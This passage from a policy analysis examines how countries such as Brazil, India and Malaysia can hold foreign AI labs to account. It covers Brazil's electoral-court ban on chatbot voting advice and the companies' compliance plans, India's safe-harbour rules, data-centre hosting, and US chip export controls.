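DeepSeek has no known subsidiary in most countries where people use its chatbot. The company told Italy's data regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator then ordered it to block the chatbot in January 2025, but DeepSeek had no office or bank account in Italy for the regulator to act against.

Fines against such a company can remain unpaid for years. Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition to police, has no office in the European Union. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it 20 million euros in 2022, and the Dutch regulator added 30.5 million in 2024. Clearview called the Dutch fine unenforceable. American courts often enforce foreign judgments that compensate a private person, but they generally refuse to collect foreign governments' fines. If a company has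 no local assets, a damages award like the one in São Paulo may therefore be easier to collect in the United States than a fine from the ANPD.

A state can still get a response from a company with no local office if it can credibly threaten to block the service. In March 2022 Moraes ordered the suspension of Telegram, which had no office in Brazil and had ignored the court. Telegram's founder apologized, blaming a problem with emails, and the company appointed a representative within days. Moraes withdrew the order before the block took full effect.

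### Which frontier labs have local offices

Google and Meta have offices in India, Brazil and Indonesia, and both earn large sums from advertising in all three. Courts and regulators there can reach far more of these companies' money than their AI products bring in. In 2022 India's competition regulator fined Google 13.4 billion rupees (about $160 million) over Android. Google paid after losing an appeal, and it also changed how it licenses Android in India.

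OpenAI announced offices in New Delhi and São Paulo in August 2025, and in February 2026 it announced plans for offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru that month. In early 2026 OpenAI was serving Southeast Asia from Singapore, and neither company had announced an office in Indonesia. xAI's main presence in Brazil and India is through X's subsidiaries. Among Chinese developers, ByteDance has substantial TikTok businesses in Brazil and Indonesia, but DeepSeek has announced no office in any of the three countries.

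An Indian court would find much less to seize at OpenAI or Anthropic than at Google. But both companies are hiring in India to sell to businesses, universities and government bodies, which usually expect local support and someone who can sign a contract. If a court pressed OpenAI's Indian subsidiary too hard, OpenAI could close it and keep the chatbot online, as X did with its platform in Brazil, but it would then find it much harder to win large Indian customers.

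## Can a national rule change how a foreign model answers?

A court can address an order to a company's local office, but it still has to order something that the company can do and that outsiders can check. Before its general election in October 2026, Brazil tried to regulate the content of chatbots' answers. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs the country's elections and writes detailed rules for them. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), signed on 3 March, bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking or recommending candidates and parties, even when the user asks. It also bars them from expressing an electoral preference or indirectly favouring or disfavouring anyone. The same article forbids them to create sexual images of candidates or campaign advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

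The scope of the ban on voting advice is unclear. A voter who lists five policies and asks which candidate supports the most of them is asking for a ranking. A factual summary of one candidate's criminal convictions might count as indirect disfavour. In the ban's defence, a chatbot gives its advice in private, where rival candidates can't see it or reply, and one popular model could give millions of people the same slant. But voters lose help that many would find useful, especially those with no time to read every manifesto.

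From 72 hours before voting ends until 24 hours after, the TSE also bans publishing or promoting new AI-made content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even if it is labeled. In lawsuits over such content, if the manipulation would be too hard for the complainant to prove, a judge can require the accused party to prove that the content is lawful.

### Changing answers without retraining

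A company can obey a ban on voting advice without training a new model. It can start every conversation with hidden instructions not to recommend candidates. It can also run a classifier, a separate program that checks each question before the model receives it or each answer before the user sees it.

The company can apply these controls to users who appear to be in Brazil, or to questions about Brazilian elections asked from anywhere. Location-based controls miss Brazilians who vote abroad and anyone using a VPN. Topic-based controls cover them, but also change the answers that a political scientist in Lisbon receives.

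None of these controls is perfectly reliable. In its court filing, OpenAI points out that the same prompt can produce different answers, so a single compliant answer proves very little.

### What the companies had to file

On 30 July the court published Ordinance 463 (TSE, 2026), which required a compliance plan from services with more than 5 million monthly users in Brazil, counted across the whole corporate group. The court could ask smaller services for a simplified plan. Companies had 17 days, until 16 August, to submit their plans.

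For each measure, a plan had to give a deadline, an expected result and the steps towards it. AI companies had to describe their safeguards against voting advice and sexual images of candidates, their defences against users who try to bypass them, and their schedule of tests before and during the election. They could choose the technical means, but the TSE ruled out generic promises and would not accept a company's word as sufficient proof.

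Companies could put sensitive evidence in a restricted version for designated court staff. The public version still had to name each measure, explain what it does and give an overall figure for its results. The court could also ask questions, order corrections or arrange a technical audit.

### Weak penalties

A company that files no plan appears on a public list of defaulters, and the court can demand the missing data directly. The company also can't register to sell political advertising. If the court rejects a plan, it withdraws that registration. Being unable to sell these ads could hurt a social network that earns money from campaigns, but OpenAI and X had no such income to lose because neither accepts political advertising in Brazil.

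An approved plan does not protect a company from penalties for breaking the ban on voting advice. Brazil's Elections Law sets a fine of 5,000 to 30,000 reais (roughly $950 to $5,700) for unlawful online campaigning, but the fine is meant for the user responsible for the content and any candidate who knowingly benefits. That fits chatbots poorly, because the company's own system wrote the answer. A candidate or party would have to ask an electoral court for an order against the company, which the court could back with daily fines. The law also lets electoral courts suspend access to offending content for up to 24 hours and double the period for each repeat offence.

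Time was also short, because the first round of voting took place on 4 October, seven weeks after the deadline for the plans. When the court demands data directly, a company has at least ten business days to respond and can get up to five more. One exchange can therefore take three weeks, so there was time for about two before the vote.

### ChatGPT: almost entirely global policy

OpenAI's American company filed its *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) on the last permitted day. In it, the company says it meets the ban through layers of general safeguards rather than a single filter for elections. These include its guidelines for model behaviour, dated December 2025, and its usage policies, in force since October 2025. Both predate the Brazilian ban and apply worldwide.

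The ordinance called for companies to list any important changes they had made to their terms or content policies to comply. OpenAI listed none and replied that its documents already contained the relevant restrictions.

Those restrictions only partly match the Brazilian ban. OpenAI's usage policies mainly prohibit campaigning with ChatGPT, for example by sending mass messages, targeting particular voters or inventing endorsements. A voter who privately asks for advice isn't campaigning. In that case, OpenAI relies on training the model to be objective. It says its safeguards are meant to ensure the "adequate handling" of requests for rankings or recommendations, but doesn't promise that ChatGPT will refuse them.

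OpenAI's global guidelines even tell the model not to avoid a subject merely because it is politically sensitive, and OpenAI counts unjustified refusals as a fault when it tests for political bias. The test uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, and another AI model grades the answers. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of the ChatGPT answers it sampled showed signs of political bias. But a chatbot that ranks candidates fairly by a voter's own priorities could pass this test and still break Brazilian law.

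OpenAI allows campaign staff in Brazil to use ChatGPT for internal work such as planning events or thinking up slogans, but only if this involves no voting recommendation or other conduct that Brazilian electoral law forbids. It also promised live vote counts from the Associated Press on election night in Brazil and the United States. The court's rules did not require the vote counts, which do not affect whether ChatGPT recommends a candidate.

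The plan leaves large gaps. It excludes products that other companies build on OpenAI's API, and OpenAI says those companies are responsible for their products. A Brazilian firm could offer a voting adviser that runs on OpenAI's model, and the court would have to find and pursue that firm. OpenAI also says the quiet period does not apply to ChatGPT, because it generates images but doesn't publish them. A user could create a picture of a candidate on election day and post it on a social network, which would have to remove it.

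Outsiders such as voters, researchers and rival companies can't judge how well OpenAI's AI safeguards work, because the company blacked out every entry in the monitoring and evidence column of the public version. This appears to conflict with the ordinance, which requires a published figure for the results of each measure. The court received the full version and could examine the evidence.

### Grok: a few changes for Brazil

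X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) has more detail specific to Brazil, although X Brasil repeats there that it is a separate company with no power over Grok. In August, more than five months after the court adopted the ban, the plan said that SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, "is implementing" a set of safeguards on voting advice. X Brasil expects all its election controls to be fully working by 4 October, the day of the first round. A voter who asked Grok for advice in September may have done so before the safeguards were complete.

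X Brasil made a clearer commitment for the quiet period. Grok's developer would temporarily restrict the creation of media showing candidates, and X would help stop Grok from publishing such images in Brazil. This is a change to the product in one country, and it ends with the election.

The easiest commitment to check concerns X's feed. From 14 August until the second round, X would stop recommending candidates' official accounts and posts to users who did not follow them. The filter, which X named Brazil2026ElectionFilter, does not affect Grok's answers. X published the filter's code, so anyone could read the criteria. Published code does not prove that X runs the same code on its servers, but a researcher could open a new account in Brazil and see whether candidates appeared in the feed.

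X Brasil also set a target of no more than 50 unlawful political advertisements in the election cycle, and aimed to catch at least 80 percent of any that got through before users had reported them. It set no comparable target for the share of Grok's answers that recommend a candidate. It said its measures on sexual images had been in use "for a long time". Brazilian officials had tested Grok in January and found X's safeguards insufficient.

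| Brazilian rule | ChatGPT, according to OpenAI | Grok, according to X Brasil |
|---|---|---|
| No voting advice or ranking of candidates | Existing worldwide training and policies | New safeguards, still unfinished in August |
| No sexual images of candidates | Existing worldwide filters | Existing safeguards |
| No new AI-made media of candidates around the vote | Rule does not apply to ChatGPT | Temporary limits in Brazil |
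| Public figures on results | Evidence column blacked out | Targets for advertising, none for Grok's answers |

The court can find out whether a chatbot gives voting advice without the company's cooperation. Its staff could ask each chatbot 50 questions from ordinary accounts in Brazil, repeating each question 20 times because the answers vary. Running the same test from another country would show whether the company had changed the service only for Brazilians. The staff would have to repeat the test whenever a company replaced its model. Under the ordinance, companies must update their plans and notify the court within 48 hours of any change that substantially affects the risks, but the company initially decides whether a new model counts as such a change.

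Each company must also send the court (TSE) a report by 19 December 2026 on how it carried out its plan. The reports must give the final result for every measure, in a form that lets people compare elections. They will arrive eight weeks after the second round, too late to help voters in 2026.

### Did the ban change the answers?

For its study "Boca de IA", the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio, a Brazilian research organization, asked chatbots whom to vote for. It did this in March 2026, before the rule took effect, and again in May, after it had.

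This kind of comparison can show that the answers changed, but not that the rule caused the change. AI companies often revise their models and hidden instructions, and some become more cautious before any election. A chatbot's answers also vary at random, so a difference could be due to chance if researchers ask only a few questions, once or twice each.

The companies' filings also give reason to doubt that the rule changed the models' answers. OpenAI reported no policy change for Brazil. X Brasil described Grok's safeguards against voting advice as unfinished in August, so they are unlikely to explain a full change by May. Either company could still have changed its model's hidden instructions in response to the rule without announcing it.

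A stronger study would compare the same chatbots' answers about elections in Brazil and in a country with no such ban, such as Portugal, on the same days and in the same language. If a chatbot stopped recommending Brazilian candidates in May but kept recommending Portuguese ones, the rule would be the most likely cause. If it stopped recommending both, a general change in company policy would be more likely.

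A similar episode began in India in February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist and Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A minister said the answer broke Indian law. On 1 March the IT ministry advised companies to get government permission before releasing unreliable AI models to the public, then dropped the permission requirement two weeks later after an industry outcry. On 12 March Google announced that Gemini would stop answering many questions about elections in India.

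Google had already announced in December 2023 that it would restrict election questions ahead of the 2024 votes around the world. The Indian minister's anger may have hastened the change in India, but Google did not need an Indian order to make it, since it applied similar restrictions in other countries holding elections, including the United States.

### Liability as a threat

A government can also leave the details to the company and hold it legally responsible for harm. In many countries, a platform has a safe harbour, which shields it from liability for what its users post as long as it meets certain conditions. If it breaks those conditions, prosecutors and victims can pursue it over the content, but they still have to prove that the content was unlawful and that the company was responsible.

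India tied this shield to AI-generated content in amended IT rules that took effect on 20 February 2026. The rules cover realistic AI-made images, audio and video. Services that let people create such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent data showing where it came from. They must also use technical measures to prevent certain unlawful material, including sexual images made without consent. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is AI-generated, check the answer and label the upload if it is. An earlier draft required labels to cover at least 10 percent of an image, but the government dropped this after companies objected.

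The government also cut the deadline for removing unlawful content from 36 hours to three after an official order. For intimate images shared without consent, the deadline fell from 24 hours to two. A large social network loses its safe harbour for AI content that breaks the rules if it knowingly allows that content or fails to act on it.

The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, argues that such short deadlines leave no time for human review and push companies to delete lawful posts automatically. The government replies that a fake video can spread across the country within hours. Both points are sound. A two-hour limit for intimate images is much easier to defend than a three-hour limit for political satire, because reviewers can often recognize an intimate image at once.

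These rules barely affect the text of a chatbot's answers because the definition covers images and sound. Gemini's answer about Modi, for example, would not need a label. Many image generators already meet part of the requirement. OpenAI says it adds signed data about an image's origin and an invisible watermark to supported ChatGPT images. To comply in India, it would mainly need to add a visible label, which it could show only to users there.

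### India's compliance officers

India's 2021 rules require large social networks to appoint three people who live in India: a compliance officer who can be prosecuted, a contact available to the police at all hours, and an officer who handles users' complaints.

Twitter missed the May 2021 deadline, and in July the government told the Delhi High Court that the company had lost its safe harbour. Police in Uttar Pradesh had already opened a case against Twitter over a video posted by users and summoned the head of its Indian business for questioning. The threat worked. In August Twitter appointed permanent staff to all three posts, at the cost of a few salaries, and the government told the court that the company now complied.

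The government probably could not remove the safe harbour by announcement. Safe harbour is a defence a company raises when somebody sues or prosecutes it, so a judge has to decide whether it applies. But a company that waits for this decision may have to defend its employees in criminal courts across the country, so it has a strong reason to settle with the ministry first.

India used the same threat over Grok. On 2 January 2026 the IT ministry wrote to X's chief compliance officer in India about the sexualized images, demanded a report within 72 hours and warned that X could lose its safe harbour. About a week later, officials said X had admitted its failings, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. India never blocked Grok, but X responded to the ministry before announcing its wider limits on 14 January.

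That response dealt mostly with material already online, and with only a tiny fraction of it. Stopping Grok from making more images was up to xAI's engineers, and India was one of several governments pressing for this.

### Brazil's Supreme Court and platform liability

Brazil changed its liability rules through the courts. Under Article 19 of the Marco Civil, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove the post. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to three that this protection was partly unconstitutional, and the ruling became final in June 2026.

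A platform can now be liable if it receives a notice about unlawful content and leaves it up. For defamation and similar offences, liability still requires a court order, because platforms would otherwise have to judge many disputes about people's reputations. For paid advertisements and content spread by bot networks, the court presumes the platform is liable even without a notice, unless the platform shows that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time. For the gravest material, such as child sexual abuse and incitement to terrorism, a platform is liable if its systems fail on a wide scale to prevent or remove it, but not for a single missed post.

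The ruling gives X more reason to remove Grok's images once they appear on the network. Its effect on private chatbot conversations is less clear. Article 19 protected platforms from liability for content that other people produce, but a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model. A victim can therefore argue that Article 19 never protected the company. The São Paulo court that ordered X to compensate a woman over Grok's images reasoned similarly.

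Liability works best when an identifiable person suffers harm and can prove it, as the woman in São Paulo could because she had the images. If a chatbot privately recommends one candidate to thousands of voters, the other candidates may never find out, and they would struggle to prove that they lost votes because of it. The Supreme Court also left election content to the electoral law and the TSE's rules, so the new liability rules do little to fill the gaps in the ban on voting advice.

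### Can a company comply in one country only?

The Brazilian filings offer a test of the dispute between Christoph, who expects companies to vary only their paperwork by market, and Iradukunda, who expects safety measures built into a model to spread everywhere. But both were writing mainly about European rules, and Brazil's economy is much smaller than Europe's.

OpenAI's filing closely fits Christoph's prediction. The company gave the Brazilian court more than 70 pages and reported no change to its policies. The court can later hold OpenAI to the commitments in the filing, but writing it was far easier for the company than changing ChatGPT would have been.

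Part of Iradukunda's argument also holds. Brazil asked companies to test their safeguards, and OpenAI answered with the tests it had run on its model GPT-5.6, including an automated search for ways around the safeguards that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's A100 chips. Repeating that work for each country would make no sense, so Brazilian users benefit from tests that OpenAI runs for everyone. But the tests originated in San Francisco, and OpenAI would have run them without the Brazilian court, so they are poor evidence that a Brazilian rule can change a model elsewhere.

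X's feed filter and temporary limits on images of candidates go beyond paperwork, because they change what people in Brazil can see or make. But they don't change the underlying model, and X has no reason to extend them to other countries, so its commitments fit neither account. A company can write such controls once, switch them on in one country for a few weeks and remove them after the vote.

A company can therefore limit both its paperwork and its changes to a model's answers to one country, using hidden instructions and a classifier to withhold voting advice there. Brazil's election rules did not require foreign labs to do anything during training or to test models before release, so they gave companies little reason to change anything elsewhere.

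Cost could still push companies towards a single worldwide rule. One Brazilian filter is cheap, but 50 countries could each define voting advice differently, with their own election dates and exceptions. A company would then have to maintain and test 50 sets of controls, and might prefer a chatbot that declines to recommend candidates anywhere. Google came close to this in 2024, when it found it simpler to have Gemini avoid many election questions than to get every answer right in every country. A middle power that wants to influence models abroad would probably achieve more by agreeing on common wording with other countries than by writing a stricter rule of its own.

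## Does hosting data centers give a state control over the AI that runs in them?

OpenAI and X could both respond to Brazil's election court without running any servers in Brazil. Many governments want AI companies' computers in their own countries, partly for the investment and partly because they expect machines inside their borders to be easier to control. A large data center is at least easy to find, because it can use as much electricity as a city and its owner needs official permission for almost every stage of construction.

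### What the host controls

The host state, often through a province or city, allots the land, issues the building permit and connects the site to electricity and water. Customs officers can hold the servers at the port. Once the data center is running, the state can tax its owner, send inspectors, seize machines through a court order or have the utility cut the power.

Malaysia uses several of these powers, mostly to protect its resources. It refuses a new data center if the company can't secure enough water without affecting households, according to *Pembangunan pusat data harus berupaya pastikan bekalan air cukup* (Saidina, 2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament in October that projects sometimes won approval without regard to the available water (Alhadjri, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*, 2026). In 2026, residents held protests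 that were the first of their kind in the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has answered such concerns by pointing to strict environmental conditions (The Star, *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Anwar*, 2026).

None of these powers covers the model itself. A model consists of parameters, which are numbers set during training that determine how it answers. Companies usually encrypt them and keep copies elsewhere. A court that seized the servers would get hardware and unreadable data. An inspector in the server hall could see the equipment and its power use, but not whether the chips were being used to help with homework or write malware. The owner of the building may know little more, since it often rents space to a cloud company, which rents computing to the lab. The lab writes the software and signs its customer contracts abroad, and the chips come from foreign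 suppliers.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) therefore examines how much AI computing is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centers, and which countries' companies supply the chips. The study covers nine cloud providers with about 70 percent of the world market and counts 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large, connected data centers. Of these, 132 had specialized AI chips, and they were in only 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Twenty-four of those countries had equipment for training models. The figures exclude smaller clouds and the data centers that labs build for themselves, but they suggest that most governments have little AI computing to inspect.

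Chatham House argues that data centers give a middle power partial gains in sovereignty even when foreign firms build them, and that energy may be its strongest lever for developing its own AI. These gains are mainly in supply, such as computing capacity for local researchers and businesses, and don't give a regulator power over a foreign lab that rents machines in the same building.

### Moving training and moving inference

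A company can easily move inference between data centers. It loads copies of the model onto chips in several of them, partly to cope with busy periods and breakdowns. If Malaysia shut one down, the company could send users' requests to Singapore or Tokyo instead. A user in Kuala Lumpur might wait an extra tenth of a second for an answer that already takes several seconds. The company would lose capacity, which matters when chips are scarce, but it could usually keep serving its customers.

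Training is harder to move because thousands of closely connected chips work on one model for weeks or months. The company's main difficulty would be finding another idle cluster of the same size. Moving the data would be easier. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can send abroad in under half an hour. The full saved state of an unfinished training run is several times larger but would still take only hours to send.

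A state that hosted a frontier training run could delay a model for users everywhere by cutting the power, which no network block can do. But a lab that feared such an interruption could train elsewhere, and American labs have done most of their largest training at home. Chinese companies have had more reason to go abroad because the United States has restricted their direct imports of advanced chips since 2022, and they have reportedly rented computing power in Southeast Asia.

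### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

A host state might hope to gain power over a foreign investor once construction is finished. The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called it the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company opens a mine, it can still invest in another country, and nobody knows whether the mine will be profitable, so the government offers low taxes and few conditions to attract the company. Once the company has built shafts and railways, it can't take them away, so the government can raise taxes, demand a share or nationalize the mine. Chile nationalized its large American-owned copper mines in 1971.

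Whether a foreign investor's bargaining position weakens over time depends on what the investor would leave behind. In *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (1987), Stephen Kobrin found little sign that it steadily weakens in manufacturing. Foreign manufacturers could keep their position by bringing in new technology or by tying a factory to a worldwide network that the host country could not replace.

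Like a mine, a data center's building, cooling system and power lines stay where they are, but much of the money goes into chips that age quickly. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on a site and $7 billion on computing equipment that loses its value evenly over five years. After three years the equipment is worth $2.8 billion, and the company must soon decide whether to buy replacements for that site or another one. The government therefore has to satisfy the investor again every few years, long after the building is finished.

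*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the politics of AI with the fight for national control of oil. An oil company that leaves a country can't take its field with it, but a lab running a chatbot can transfer the work over a network without moving any machines. The lab may also have little money in the site. If it rents computing from a cloud company in a Malaysian-owned building, a hostile government would hurt the Malaysian landlord first, then the cloud company, and perhaps the lab least of all.

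Because AI chips soon become outdated, a data center without access to the next generation will gradually lose customers to one that has it. Each upgrade therefore gives new leverage to whoever controls chip exports. In Vernon's account, the host's bargaining power grows over time, but here the United States may gain instead, because its companies design most of the chips.

### Johor and the chip permits

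Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, grew into a data center hub after Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019. It drew $35 billion in investment after the moratorium, according to Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026). Singapore later allowed limited growth again, but developers had already found cheaper land and power in Johor.

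Malaysia had 117 approved data center projects in November 2026. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, puts their combined maximum demand at about 23,500 megawatts. That exceeds Peninsular Malaysia's peak demand in 2024, so much of the capacity will take years to build and may never be built. Data centers and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2 percent of the national total. A government that depends this much on one industry stands to lose a lot of money if it threatens that industry's customers.

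On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. The trade ministry said the measure would close regulatory gaps while it considered adding the chips to its list of controlled goods, according to SpaceDaily's *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025). The ministry relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which lets it control unlisted goods if someone knows or reasonably believes that they may help spread weapons of mass destruction. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* links the directive to concern that traders were using Malaysia to evade American export controls.

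Malaysia's trade minister at the time, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times in March 2025 that the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. The permit rule then came about a week after reports that the United States might restrict chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand (Chee 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*). This doesn't prove that American officials requested the rule, but Malaysia had a strong reason to show that it could police the trade.

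The permits apply to chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. If a Chinese company rents chips in Johor over a network, the chips stay in Johor and nobody needs a permit.

### The US rule on remote use

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers remote use of advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, issued it as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters need a license to send these chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries, so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

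The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines the speed of the chips with the length of the numbers they process. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Labs train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule could cover customers far smaller than those labs. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social network's feed.

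A company can't avoid the limit by dividing its work among several data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds together sites connected to share work and data as a unified whole. The rule also applies when the chips' use changes after delivery. A data center in Johor that bought its chips for Malaysian customers would need a license before offering a Chinese lab computing above the limit, even if it was not a party to the original export.

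Data centers already providing that much computing to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". This is a sharp change from the guidance the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued on 31 May. Under that guidance, chips for Chinese-headquartered companies needed a license even outside China, but genuine data center operators did not have to stop ongoing use. Quartz (2026) reports that the dispute then was whether Chinese companies had acquired advanced chips without licenses through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia.

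A separate part of the November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, no matter who will use them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the parties meet reporting requirements. American cloud companies can therefore expand in Johor with less paperwork than a Malaysian competitor. The rule also includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

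The United States can restrict foreign labs' use of data centers in other countries because it claims authority over chips made with American technology, wherever they are. Malaysian law may not require a Malaysian data center to refuse a Chinese customer, but the data center needs American permission to keep buying the best chips. The United States therefore exercises most of the control that exists over foreign labs' computing in third countries.

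The effects in Malaysia began before the rule was published. Bankers said on 13 November that about half the financing deals for upcoming data centers had been halted, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. Both figures are rough estimates by people in the industry. Data centers that serve social networks, online shops or American customers may lose much less.

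### How Malaysia responded

Johari, the trade minister, said on 18 November that operators should comply with the American rule, and that Malaysia would ask Washington how it applied to services for third parties. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips illegally. "We cannot simply accuse," he said in remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and he asked for the shipping documents.

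The United States needs Malaysia's help with enforcement because American officials can't enter a Johor data center at will. Malaysian inspectors can check which machines are there and ask the operator who rents them. Malaysia can therefore make American enforcement easier or harder, which gives it bargaining power with Washington but doesn't give it power over how a lab builds its models.

On 24 November the United States added seven firms to a trade blacklist that bars them from buying advanced chips. They included Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies evading export controls, and Speedmatrix, a Malaysian firm. According to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), The New York Times had reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data center for Alibaba, a Chinese technology company that develops AI models.

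Malaysia's trade ministry responded the same day, saying the investment authority would advise every data center operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven firms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*.

A week later Anwar accepted an American condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia be exported only to the United States. But he rejected any condition that would stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His comments were mainly about manufacturing and exports. He can keep Malaysia open to Chinese investors but can't supply them with Nvidia chips without a license from Washington.

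### What India, Brazil and Indonesia offer

Other middle powers are still competing to attract data centers. The table lists some of the largest announced investments, with the main terms for investors and for data.

| | India | Brazil | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large announced investments | Amazon: $35 billion by 2030 across all its businesses. Microsoft: $17.5 billion. Google: $15 billion | TikTok: more than 200 billion reais (about $37 billion) in Ceará | Microsoft: $1.7 billion over four years |
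| Tax terms | 2026 budget: tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies using Indian data centers | September 2025 measure suspended federal taxes on equipment; it lapsed in February 2026 | Income-tax holidays of up to 20 years for large investments in favored industries |
| Data storage | Payment data must stay in India; most other personal data may leave unless the government restricts it | Personal data may leave if legal safeguards apply | Public bodies generally store data in the country; most private firms may store it abroad if authorities can get access |
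| Conditions for tax benefits | Foreign cloud companies must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller | At least 10 percent of capacity for the domestic market, plus research spending and environmental standards | Mainly the industry and the size of the investment |

None of these tax terms appears to require a company to test its models, refuse certain requests or follow a national AI rule. The governments instead ask for investment, clean energy or local capacity. India's condition comes closest to regulation, since it requires a foreign cloud company to serve Indian customers through a local reseller.

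Requiring companies to store data in a country gives its government limited control over AI. An AI company can keep the required records in Mumbai and run its model in Singapore, unless the law also forbids processing abroad. Storing the records in Mumbai may make them easier for the police or a regulator to obtain, but it doesn't let the government change the model's answers.

The November rule names five countries, including Brazil and Indonesia but not India, so data centers in Brazil and Indonesia also depend on American licenses. TikTok's Brazilian project faces another restriction because TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is headquartered in China, and Chinese-headquartered companies already needed a license for advanced American chips anywhere. The exemption for recommender systems may cover TikTok's system for choosing videos, but it wouldn't cover training a chatbot.

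American suppliers including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI sell "sovereign" services that promise governments more control over data and computing. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these services can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. Local staff may manage the building and hold the encryption keys while the chips and software updates still come from the United States.

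### Could a host use a data center to enforce an AI rule?

No host state appears to have cut off a data center customer to enforce its own rule about how a model behaves. Malaysia's notice about the seven blacklisted firms is the closest case. The government asked local operators to refuse particular customers, but it did so to support American export controls, and the notice was only advisory.

A shutdown would also be poorly targeted in most disputes about chatbots. Malaysian users' questions may go to servers in Singapore or the United States, while a data center in Johor serves people all over Asia. If Malaysia cut the power there to punish a company for harming Malaysian teenagers, it would disrupt service for foreigners and might not affect the teenagers' access.

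Host states have a better chance of enforcing rules about the computing itself. A government could require operators to report any customer renting more than a set number of chips for more than a few weeks. It would then know who might be training a large model on its territory, though not what the model could do. Operators will already have to investigate their customers' ownership to satisfy the American rule, so keeping a similar record for the host government would add relatively little work.

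A state can best impose a duty to report large AI customers before it approves a new site or a larger power connection, even though investors, by Vernon's argument, are strongest before they build. Data centers often grow in stages, and a company that wants another 100 megawatts must return to the grid operator. Malaysia already refuses projects over water, so it could in principle refuse an expansion until the operator agrees to report these customers. Developers might respond by choosing Thailand or Indonesia, as they chose Johor when Singapore stopped approving new sites. They would have less reason to leave if the main hosts in the region adopted the same reporting rule.

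## Can business use be governed through cloud resellers and regulated customers?

A government that wants to govern business use of AI can put pressure on the firms that sell access to models locally, or on customers that already answer to a regulator, such as banks and public agencies. Requiring data centers to report large customers would mainly reveal who trains models, and most businesses only use models that others have trained.

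### Four ways to buy a model

An insurer in Mumbai that wants a frontier model to summarize claims can open an account directly with a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The lab then holds the contract, knows who the customer is, receives the claims and can close the account.

The insurer may prefer to buy from the cloud provider that already stores its records. Amazon's Bedrock catalogue includes Anthropic's Claude, and Microsoft's catalogue includes OpenAI's models. The insurer pays the cloud provider and usually also accepts the lab's terms of use. Amazon has said it does not pass Bedrock customers' prompts to the models' developers, so Anthropic may know little about a business that uses Claude through Bedrock every day.

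A local reseller can sell the same service in rupees, handle the tax and answer support calls. Amazon's cloud business does this in India through its own subsidiary, while Microsoft relies heavily on independent partners. The insurer owes the reseller its monthly payment but often has to accept the cloud provider's terms too.

Finally, the insurer may buy claims software with a "summarize" button. The software company sends each claim to a model and pays for the answer. The lab sees only the software company's account and may never learn that the insurer exists.

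| How the insurer buys | Main contract | Who knows the insurer | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the lab | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| From a cloud catalogue | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider; the lab can withdraw the model from all customers |
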